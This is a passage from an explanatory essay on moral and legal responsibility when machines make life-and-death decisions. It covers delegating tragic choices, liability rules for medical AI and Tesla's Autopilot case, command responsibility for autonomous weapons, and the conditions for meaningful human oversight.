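By 2022, Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has a duty to save both but can save only one.

Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist. They say that if the doctor cannot save both patients, she has no duty to save both, or that her duty to save the one with more years to live outweighs her duty to save the other. Danaher replies with a comparison from Williams. If you think you married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, you drop the belief, but if you want two holidays and can take only one, you may still regret missing the other. Danaher argues that moral conflicts are like the choice between holidays, because the doctor may still feel that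 she failed the patient who died, even if she chose correctly.

People can deny that a choice is tragic, make it themselves and live with it, or ask someone else to make it. Asking someone else only passes the burden to them. Social media companies, for example, employ people to look at disturbing posts so that users don't have to, and many of those workers find the job distressing. Danaher argues that machines would not suffer from making the choice, so delegating it to them could relieve doctors without burdening anyone else. But this works only if we do not look for a person to blame for the outcome.

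He limits the claim to cases where the machine is reliable and takes account of the competing values, people have openly debated the handover beforehand, and they keep enough hard choices for themselves to stay in practice at moral judgement.

The first objection is that a lottery would do the same job as a machine. Danaher agrees when the claims are evenly balanced, but many are not. A health service that divides its budget among hundreds of treatments needs to weigh them against each other, and a lottery would ignore most of what the service knows about them.

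Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep their responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for how they divided the budget themselves, he sees no reason why they should escape that responsibility by using a program. Danaher answers that two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field are responsible for choosing her, but not for where she puts the boundary. He also doubts that people should bear so much responsibility for tragic choices in the first place.

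The arbitrator is an imperfect comparison, because she can explain her decision and the farmers can blame her if it is corrupt. The British liver scheme is closer to what Danaher has in mind, and there the burden moved to the people who set the formula. They still had to choose between helping older and younger patients, but they did not have to decide which of two particular people would live. That may well be easier to bear, which gives Danaher part of what he wants. But the people who set the formula are still responsible, so the scheme is not a case in which nobody is.

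Another objection is that organisations will use machines to hide their own choices, which Alan Rubel and colleagues call "agency laundering". Danaher accepts this danger and would require an open discussion of whether a choice is really tragic. That discussion matters because an insurer that wants to deny care has a reason to describe its decisions as tragic. His argument does not cover ordinary errors, such as a program missing a tumour or a drone attacking a surrendering soldier, because these do not resolve a moral dilemma.

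Finally, a machine may make tragic choices harder to ignore, because programmers must state exactly how much each value counts. Danaher concedes this, but says designers could sometimes choose an opaque system that blends the values without revealing how. This is the least convincing part of his case. An opaque liver formula might have spared its designers some discomfort, but younger patients could not have shown that it gave them lower scores.

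### Being owed a decision by a person

One objection would remain even if someone could always answer for what a machine did. Suppose a hospital director accepts full responsibility for every decision a program makes and can explain each one. A patient might still object that nobody who understands what it means to die had considered whether to continue her treatment.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, develops this objection mainly for doctors and judges, who already have duties to the particular people they decide about. It rests on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as moral agents. Susienka argues that this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of a life-changing decision. That person has to understand what the decision means for this individual's life and endorse it as her own. A doctor who only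 reports a program's conclusion does not bear that weight, even if the conclusion is correct.

On this view, machines cannot take her place because they lack self-awareness and do not share our vulnerability. Susienka cites Duncan Purves and colleagues, who argue that robots cannot in principle make moral judgements, since these require abilities such as moral imagination. A program might make the same decision as a wise doctor, but it would not care whether the decision was right.

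She thinks handing over such decisions also harms the people who hand them over. A judge who only reads out a program's sentence may stop asking whether the law is too harsh, which the judge might have realised when having to impose the sentence personally. She argues that people who no longer expect to make hard decisions may also stop feeling responsible for their society.

The objection is easiest to accept when the human alternative is good, because a human decision-maker makes recognition possible but does not guarantee it. A doctor who has known a patient for years can offer the kind of attention Susienka describes, but an officer approving a target every 20 seconds doesn't have time to. The members of the Seattle committee understood what was at stake and still favoured people like themselves.

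Susienka also objects that a program judges people by statistics about others like them, when each person deserves a judgement about their own case. This goes too far, since doctors also learn from earlier patients what to expect. Her objection is stronger when a program leaves out something important about a patient that a doctor could have noticed by talking to them.

### Would the victims rather live?

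The obvious reply is that most people would rather survive a machine's decision than die from a person's. At the error rates in the earlier example, doctors would miss the disease in 600 of 10,000 patients who have it (6%), and the program would miss it in 400 (4%). A patient who does not know whether her disease would be missed has a strong reason to choose the program, and she may not think being taken seriously by a doctor is worth a 50% higher chance of a missed diagnosis.

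Susienka can accept much of this. She claims only that something is lost, and allows that the loss may sometimes be worth it. She also accepts that someone who has suffered biased treatment might prefer a machine. If patients may choose for themselves, using the program need not be disrespectful to them.

The reply does not apply equally to everyone. Some of the program's 400 mistakes may affect patients whom the doctors would have diagnosed correctly. If there are 100 such patients, the program helps 300 others but leaves these 100 worse off than a doctor would have. Many safety improvements, including new drugs with different side effects, also help some people and harm others, so this objection is not decisive. But "the victims would prefer to live" is an argument about people who do not yet know which group they belong to, and it would be little comfort to the family of someone in the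 smaller group.

A patient can also agree to a machine's decision in a way that a pedestrian or an enemy soldier cannot. A weapon's accuracy may benefit nearby civilians, but it does not benefit the soldier it targets. The weapon's defenders have to justify it by the lives it spares, while the dignity objection concerns the person it is meant to kill.

The reply is weakest when there is no correct answer for the machine to find, as with the decision to stop treating a dying patient. Nobody then gives up a measurable chance of survival by having a person decide. It would therefore be reasonable to let programs make more diagnoses while reserving these judgements for people, provided those people have time to make them properly.

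### Whether responsibility fades or ends

Gradual delegation makes it harder to say when a responsibility gap begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* interprets Matthias as saying that people become less responsible as they lose control. Sparrow agrees that the problem grows with a weapon's autonomy, but adds that "at some point" it is no longer fair to hold the commander responsible, though he says this point is fuzzy.

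Both may be right. A commander can lose control little by little while punishment remains a yes-or-no decision, just as people grow up gradually but a court must treat a defendant as either a child or an adult. If so, an army or a hospital will never see a clear moment when responsibility ends, so it cannot rely on noticing in time.

Dividing a transfer into steps creates a different problem, even when the machine is entirely predictable. Suppose three independent safeguards each stop 90% of a machine's dangerous errors, and managers remove them one at a time:

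| Safeguards left | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 | Increase from the latest removal |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | – |
| Two | 10 | 9 |
| One | 100 | 90 |
| None | 1,000 | 900 |

The increase in errors at each step is a poor measure of blame. By that measure, the manager who removed the last safeguard would be responsible for 900 of the errors and the first manager for only 9, even though the safeguards were equally good. If the managers had acted in a different order, their shares would have changed too. Each could also say that the disaster would not have happened without the others.

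It is fairer to judge each manager by what she knew. The first may have reasonably relied on the two remaining safeguards, but the last had no such excuse if she knew no others were left. If she did not know, the failure may lie with whoever should have kept track. An organisation can avoid this gap in active responsibility by assigning someone to review the whole arrangement before each change.

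Gradual delegation can also make some people more responsible. A hospital that has used a program for five years knows much more about the program's failures than it did on the first day, even if its doctors now have less control over each case. The first death of a particular kind may have been impossible to foresee, but once an investigation has explained it, managers who change nothing can no longer claim that they could not have foreseen another.

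## How the law reassigns liability

A court can order compensation for a death even when nobody deserves blame for it. Legislators can require the machine's maker, its user, an insurer or the state to pay. Their choice determines what a bereaved family has to prove and who saves money by preventing further deaths.

### One missed diagnosis under three rules

Suppose a program examines a chest scan and misses a blood clot in the lung. The doctor agrees with the program and sends the patient home, where she dies. As in the earlier example, the program misses 4% of cases, fewer than doctors miss when working alone. The family's loss comes to €1 million.

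Under negligence law, the family has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death. The doctor can reply that she relied on a program with a better record than her own. The developer can show that it tested the program thoroughly, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff. If all of them are right, the family receives no compensation.

A patient may get no compensation even when a doctor was careless. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. Britain's highest court awarded him nothing for the lost chance, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

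Under strict product liability, even a careful maker has to pay if its product was defective. But a missed clot does not prove a defect, since no program finds every clot. If investigators discovered that the program misses 15% of clots on images from one common type of scanner, and that the maker never warned hospitals, a court would probably call that a defect and order the maker to pay. Without such evidence, the family could lose again.

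Under no-fault compensation, a public fund or an insurer pays for injuries that meet set criteria, and nobody has to prove carelessness or a defect. New Zealand's scheme, in place since 1974, covers many injuries from medical treatment, and in return people give up most rights to sue for compensation. The family would still have to show that the missed diagnosis contributed to the death. A fund also usually pays less than a court would award.

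| Rule | What the family has to show | Who pays | What a payment leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone's lack of reasonable care caused the death | The careless party, or an employer or insurer | Whether that person could have done any better |
| Strict product liability | A defect caused the death | The maker | Whether anyone at the company did anything wrong |
| No-fault compensation | The injury meets the scheme's criteria | The fund | Whether there was carelessness or a defect at all |

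Negligence is the form of liability closest to blame, but courts can find someone negligent whom few people would blame. English courts hold a junior doctor to the standard of a competent doctor in the same post, however inexperienced she is. She may therefore be legally negligent even though she did her best, and her employer normally pays. Many cases also settle before a court rules, as Uber's did with Elaine Herzberg's family.

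The rules also give makers different reasons to be careful. Suppose correcting the scanner fault would cost €3 million and prevent five deaths, each worth €1 million in damages. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the tugboat decision, proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. By this test, a maker that leaves the fault in place is negligent. A maker under strict liability has the same financial reason to correct it. If the correction cost €7 million, neither rule would make it worthwhile, but only strict liability would make the maker pay for the five deaths.

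That calculation assumes every family can prove its case. If only two of the five could, the maker would expect to pay €2 million and would save money by not fixing the fault. A no-fault fund would have to charge a higher levy for dangerous products, because a uniform levy gives no maker a reason to spend money on safety.

### Charging the maker without proof of fault

The European Union has tried to make such claims easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 law still applies to older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

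Claimants still have to prove a defect, the harm, and a causal link between them. But a court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction causes the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

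A missed clot is probably not an obvious malfunction, because even a good program misses some clots. The family would do better with the broader presumption, because the 15% miss rate on one scanner would be good evidence that a defect is likely. The directive makes the claim easier to win, but families still have to find some sign that the program is defective.

The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. The maker of Matthias's robot dog therefore could not escape liability merely because the dog learned to gallop in the family's garden. Makers remain responsible for updates under their control and for failing to supply updates needed to keep a product safe.

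However, a maker can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence protects the maker in roughly the situation that worried Matthias and Sparrow. EU countries may restrict the defence, and where they do, the family is more likely to be paid.

The directive also doesn't help much if the program was sound but the hospital used it badly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. Opponents thought the new product rules made this unnecessary. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it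 foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against a careless hospital therefore still depend on national law.

### Sharing the damages between driver and carmaker

American juries often divide responsibility by percentage, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

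McGee, the driver, admitted that he had not been driving safely. As Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, Judge Beth Bloom held that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury decide whether Tesla had designed the system badly and failed to warn about its risks. She noted that the warnings might be hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

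According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a law firm's account from the defence side, the design claim was that drivers could switch Autopilot on in unsafe conditions and that the system did not adequately check whether they were paying attention. Tesla replied that the driver, McGee, had misused the car. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury valued the loss suffered by Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, so Tesla owed her estate 33% of that, or $19.5 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of Angulo's damages at $23.1 million, which implies a total of $70 million for him. Tesla therefore owed about $42.6 million of the combined $129 million.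 The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

In Florida, each party usually pays only its own share of the compensation. McGee had already settled with the victims, so what they received for his 67% depended on that settlement. Under the EU directive, a maker's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else also contributed to the harm. If Autopilot was defective, Tesla would owe the whole loss and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. This protects victims when the driver has little money, but it makes the maker pay for much of the driver's carelessness.

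Sharing fault gives both parties a reason to take care. The driver cannot escape liability by blaming the car, and the carmaker gains by designing for the inattention it can expect. But juries have no agreed method for setting the percentages. If the jury had put Tesla's share at 20%, Tesla would have owed $25.8 million in compensation. Juries can also reach very different results, and they may have more sympathy for someone outside the car. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame.

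The punitive award is closer than the percentages to a judgment that Tesla deserves blame, and it is the larger part of the $243 million Tesla was ordered to pay. Florida generally limits punitive awards to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if it is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, or $387 million if it is based on the victims' whole loss. Tesla argued that the award broke Florida law and that the verdict "flies in the face of" common sense, as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The company had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

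Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to a federal appeals court. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) announces a brief in which business groups ask that court to overturn the verdict. They object to a duty to adopt safety features that are not yet standard in the industry, much as the tugboat owners objected to a duty to carry radios. As of July, the appeal was pending.

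### Moving liability with control

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* distinguishes cars that need a driver's attention from cars that do not. The government can authorise a car as automated only if it can travel safely and legally, in stated places and conditions, without anyone watching the road in order to intervene. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping it up to that standard.

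*Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, covers the person in the driving seat. While the car drives itself, this person is a "user-in-charge", who could take control but is not doing so. The user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the car drives, even if it kills someone. She must still be qualified to drive, and she can go to prison for setting off in a car whose dangerous condition would have been obvious to a careful user.

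The car can end this immunity with a transition demand, a signal that she must take control within a set period. If she has not done so when the period ends, she becomes liable again as the driver. But the car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond, and she keeps her immunity if its failure to do that leads to the offence. She also keeps it if she takes over and the car's earlier driving then causes a crash, provided she drives as carefully as a competent driver would.

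Much therefore depends on the length of the transition period. The Act requires only that the period be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 310 metres in ten seconds, and a user who has been reading needs part of that time to understand what is happening on the road. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) leaves the handover to later rules.

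Immunity could also be difficult to prove. The user has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The car's data would usually settle both points, but she may not have it. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to such data as one of the main unresolved issues for insurers.

Anyone who has to monitor the road is an ordinary driver under the Act, however much of the driving the car does, so the immunity would not have covered McGee or Uber's safety driver in Tempe. This clear distinction should stop companies from selling a car as self-driving while treating its owner as the backup, but drivers of partly automated cars still have to do the kind of monitoring that people do badly. New marketing rules may reduce the confusion. From 7 January 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated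 Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026), sellers who call an unauthorised car "self-driving" or "autonomous" risk up to two years in prison.

The immunity does not mean that prosecutors will charge the company with dangerous driving instead. If an authorised car breaks traffic law, the government can order the company to prevent a repetition and compensate road users, and it can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act's heaviest penalties in this area are for dishonesty. Giving false safety information or withholding safety information carries up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. Managers who consent to the offence also commit it, as does the employee named as responsible for the information, unless that employee took all reasonable care.

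These penalties encourage companies to be open with regulators, which matters because Cruise admitted giving investigators a false report. But if an honest company's car kills a pedestrian through an error nobody foresaw, there may be no one to convict.

The pedestrian's family would still receive compensation. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the car's insurer pays first when a self-driving car causes an accident, and can then claim the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. The family does not have to sue a technology company or prove a defect. The insurer has more money and expertise for a dispute with the manufacturer, and a financial reason to pursue it. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault, and may refuse to compensate an owner who ignored a safety-critical software update.

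Drivers in Britain cannot use the new immunity until ministers authorise the first car under the 2024 Act, and ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. In June 2026 the transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026) announced a consultation on a draft, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, and said the final version would go to Parliament in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027.

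### When a defendant blames the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state's ordinary liability rules otherwise still apply.

In 2024 Air Canada made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot had misinformed a grieving customer about fares. The airline said the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

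Under AB 316, the patient's family would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the death, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with others, but a hospital could not defend itself by saying "the program decided". The law is therefore most useful against an organisation that could have prevented the harm but points to the machine's independence instead. Developers and hospitals also have a reason to agree in advance who will check what, since neither can blame the program.

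### Keeping a person on duty

The EU's AI Act is meant to keep someone in a position to prevent the harm. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

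These duties fall mainly on the provider and the user organisation, which can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. That is better than just holding a named doctor responsible. A hospital that gives its doctor 20 seconds per scan would have trouble showing that it had supported her. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. An organisation could show training records and a stop button even if its staff approve nearly everything. Experiments also suggest that making people aware of automation bias does not reliably prevent it.

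A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI, including this requirement. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as ranking emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once Article 14 applies, a family seeking compensation can ask the court to presume that the product was defective if it proves a relevant breach. Until then, the family has to rely on breaches of other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

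### Commanders and states

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and a soldier's family usually cannot sue an enemy army's supplier. The law of war instead holds commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes in some circumstances. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty if three conditions hold:

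1. The commander had effective control over forces that committed a crime.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

An autonomous weapon does not fit this rule well. It cannot form criminal intent, so if it attacks surrendering soldiers on its own, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander personally committed a crime by launching it. That is straightforward if she intended to kill civilians, but much harder if she expected the weapon to avoid them.

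The knowledge condition is a further obstacle. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a narrower test than the Rome Statute's. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat general in Bosnia, its appeals judges held that a superior must have had information that put him on notice of the crimes, and that carelessly failing to find out was not enough. Malik and colleagues add that a machine may act so fast that there is no warning before the harm.

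An officer judged by the Blaškić test may be less likely to be held liable if nobody sends her reports of the weapon's mistakes, although deliberately avoiding them is no defence. The "should have known" test gives her more reason to ask about mistakes. Under either test, her liability is easier to prove once she has heard of the weapon's first wrongful attacks.

The difficulty remains when a human approves the target. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI system recommends with a confidence of 0.94. Other people spent 16 hours studying the target's movements, and the officer's lawyer has 30 seconds to advise her. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have done, but the article finds no published Australian doctrine on what such a commander should check in 90 seconds.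 Without such doctrine, a court would have to work out the standard after the strike, when its outcome is known.

Holding the state responsible avoids the need to find a guilty individual. Under international law, a state is already responsible for what its armed forces do, and Malik and colleagues argue that this applies whether a person or a machine carried out the act. But states normally owe this responsibility to other states, and victims rarely have a court where they can claim compensation themselves.

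In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should have to pay for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Her proposal resembles strict product liability, except that the state is liable instead of the manufacturer. It would give armies a financial reason to test weapons and limit where they use them. Prosecutors could still charge anyone who committed a war crime. In a 2022 article with the same title, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

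A rich state might treat these payments as an ordinary cost of war. If it owed $100,000 for each civilian death, 1,000 deaths would cost it $100 million, about the price of one advanced fighter jet, so the amount would have to be much higher to restrain it. States would also have to accept a tribunal that could order them to pay, and those that expect to use autonomous weapons heavily have less reason than others to agree.

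Such a rule would still spare the families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia the difficult task of proving whether a person or the drone's computer chose the propane tank. They would have to prove that the drone was Russian and that the attack was unlawful. Russia would then owe them compensation, if a tribunal had the power to order it.

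## What keeps a person in control and answerable

Compensation reaches a family only after someone has died, and preventing the death requires someone to control the machine beforehand. Diplomats and lawmakers often demand "meaningful human control" without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions, tracking and tracing, which it develops for weapons but also applies to cars and hospitals.

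### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A powerful drug can make someone unresponsive to reasons, while a brainwashed person may respond to reasons that are really someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, so they apply both conditions to the people and the machine together.

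Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If a commander would call off an attack because children are present, the system has to detect the children and call it off too. Good results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The bedside defibrillator that shocked a man eating an apple similarly responded to the signal from its electrodes and not to his condition.

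Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that people may justifiably blame him or her for those effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, no one meets the condition, even though many people are involved.

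A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is to blame for the result. The definition also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. An insurer's program that ends care early might closely track the insurer's wish to save money, and a patient could reasonably object that those are the wrong reasons. The definition does not specify how reliably a system must respond to those reasons either, so an institution has to decide that for each use.

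### A hospital alarm that nobody controls

Monitors in intensive care sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or another reading crosses a set limit. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 beds at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that indicated one of six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Of the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment, leaving about 12 for longer episodes.

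An alarm is meant to bring a nurse to a patient who needs help, and these monitors tracked that need poorly. A patient brushing his teeth can disturb the signal enough to set off the alarm for a lethal heart rhythm. In 2010 a monitor at another hospital correctly sounded several alarms for a patient's slow heart rate before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which staff stop noticing alarms because there are so many, had contributed to the patient's death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the staff as part of the system, so on their view the system failed to track the patient's need even though the monitor worked.

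ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, says the body that accredits hospitals received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. Hospitals are known to underreport these events.

Tracing is difficult because several parties control the settings. The manufacturer writes the algorithm and fixes some alarms permanently, the hospital chooses the starting limits, and nurses adjust them for each patient. The San Francisco hospital set the default upper limit for heart rate at 130 beats a minute instead of the manufacturer's 150. It also replaced the manufacturer's silent message for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, with a sound. Each choice might bring help sooner. But Drew's team needed a special version of the software to record every alarm, so the people who chose the settings probably could not see how much noise those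 settings would cause.

Suppose the hospital adds a program that proposes which alarms to dismiss and asks a nurse to approve each proposal. With two patients, she would get about 187 requests in a 12-hour shift. If she approves every one, she gives the same answer whether the patient is brushing his teeth or dying, so tracking fails. She may also assume that the developers have made the program safe, while they assume that she looks at each patient. Unless someone else understands the program's limits and accepts responsibility for using it, tracing fails too. The hospital could show that a nurse approved every dismissal, even though she had no more control than if she had been absent.

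### What an overseer needs

A hospital that wants the nurse's approval to mean something has to know what she lacks. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change what the system does, or the effects | The stop button is broken, or nobody acts on her objections |
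| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it | She has only a few seconds for each case |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risks | Her employer rewards her for clearing cases quickly |

Some gaps in epistemic access are easy to close. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports how accurate each kind of alarm was in the San Francisco data. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation were right 68.7% of the time, while those for an unusually slow rhythm in the lower chambers of the heart were right only 3.3% of the time. A nurse who knows these figures can judge how likely an alarm is to be right better than one who only hears it, though she still cannot safely ignore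 the less accurate kind.

Sterz and colleagues point out that moral responsibility also requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who lacks any of these cannot reliably protect patients, and it is unfair to blame her for failing to do so unless the lack is her own fault. A hospital that gives its doctors no time to check a program therefore cannot justify this by saying that the doctors will answer for the program's mistakes.

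Overseers who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But if only overrides require a report, an overseer who suspects an error but cannot prove it may let it pass. Requiring reports on a sample of approvals as well would reduce the bias toward approval. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work satisfying also helps, because it makes good intentions more likely, but accepts that designers cannot stop people with bad intentions.

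Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge the four conditions require, leaving that to be decided in each context. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) instead judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, after counting the risks that the overseer introduces. A hospital can apply that standard only by measuring how its reviewers affect outcomes.

### The case against requiring oversight

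Lawmakers rarely ask for such measurements. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on such oversight. None of those that demand "meaningful" oversight defines the term. Many rely on people's freedom to override the algorithm, but American judges with this freedom often override advice to release defendants, which increases detention. Others rely on explanations, which in some experiments made people trust wrong recommendations more.

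Green thinks these rules fail to prevent harm and also cause it, by making bad algorithms look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence under appeal, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green replies that if the scores don't change sentences, there is no reason to use them. If they do, he argues, the court should have examined whether they were good enough to be used that way.

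Oversight rules can also move blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed careless investigators. The officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but their superiors had chosen to give them a tool that the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes a similar risk for drone swarms in disaster relief. Organisations turn the principle of human control into checklists and then into on-screen prompts, and the operator may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical way to object.

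Green would require an institution to prove, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. Developers would test the arrangement first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who will use it. The institution would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. After adoption, the institution would keep monitoring the results. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets no minimum for overseers' performance.

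His evidence comes largely from courts, policing and experiments with laypeople, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors. The evidence therefore undermines any rule that assumes oversight works, though it does not show that oversight always fails. Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths, as with self-driving cars, but a limited trial in which doctors still decide every case would partly address that concern.

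### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

An institution that had to prove its oversight worked could combine the measures below. Researchers have tested the first most directly. The case for the rest depends mainly on arithmetic, argument or practice in other fields.

| Measure | State of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A human judgement before the machine's output appears | Tested, with mixed results | Little or no staff time saved |
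| Planted test cases | Proposed for AI; airports use them | Staff time, and care that no planted case affects a patient |
| A cap on cases per reviewer | Proposed for AI; laboratories use one | More staff, or fewer cases |
| Regular unaided practice | Proposed; benefit for catching machine errors unproven | Extra errors during practice |
| Limits on place and time | Widely used; separate effect hard to measure | Benefits lost outside the limits |
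| A named official for each extension of authority | Proposed | Slower decisions, and a possible scapegoat |
| Reversal conditions fixed in advance | Proposed for AI; drug trials use similar rules | Some needless reversals, and staff kept ready |

Green, like Sterz and colleagues, cites experiments in which people used a machine's advice better when they had to think about the case themselves first. Sterz and colleagues add that users are less willing to accept systems that require this. The benefit is not guaranteed, since Holbrook's participants also answered first but mostly gave way when the robot disagreed. A hospital could guard against this by sending disagreements between a doctor and the program to a second doctor, who would not know which answer came from the program.

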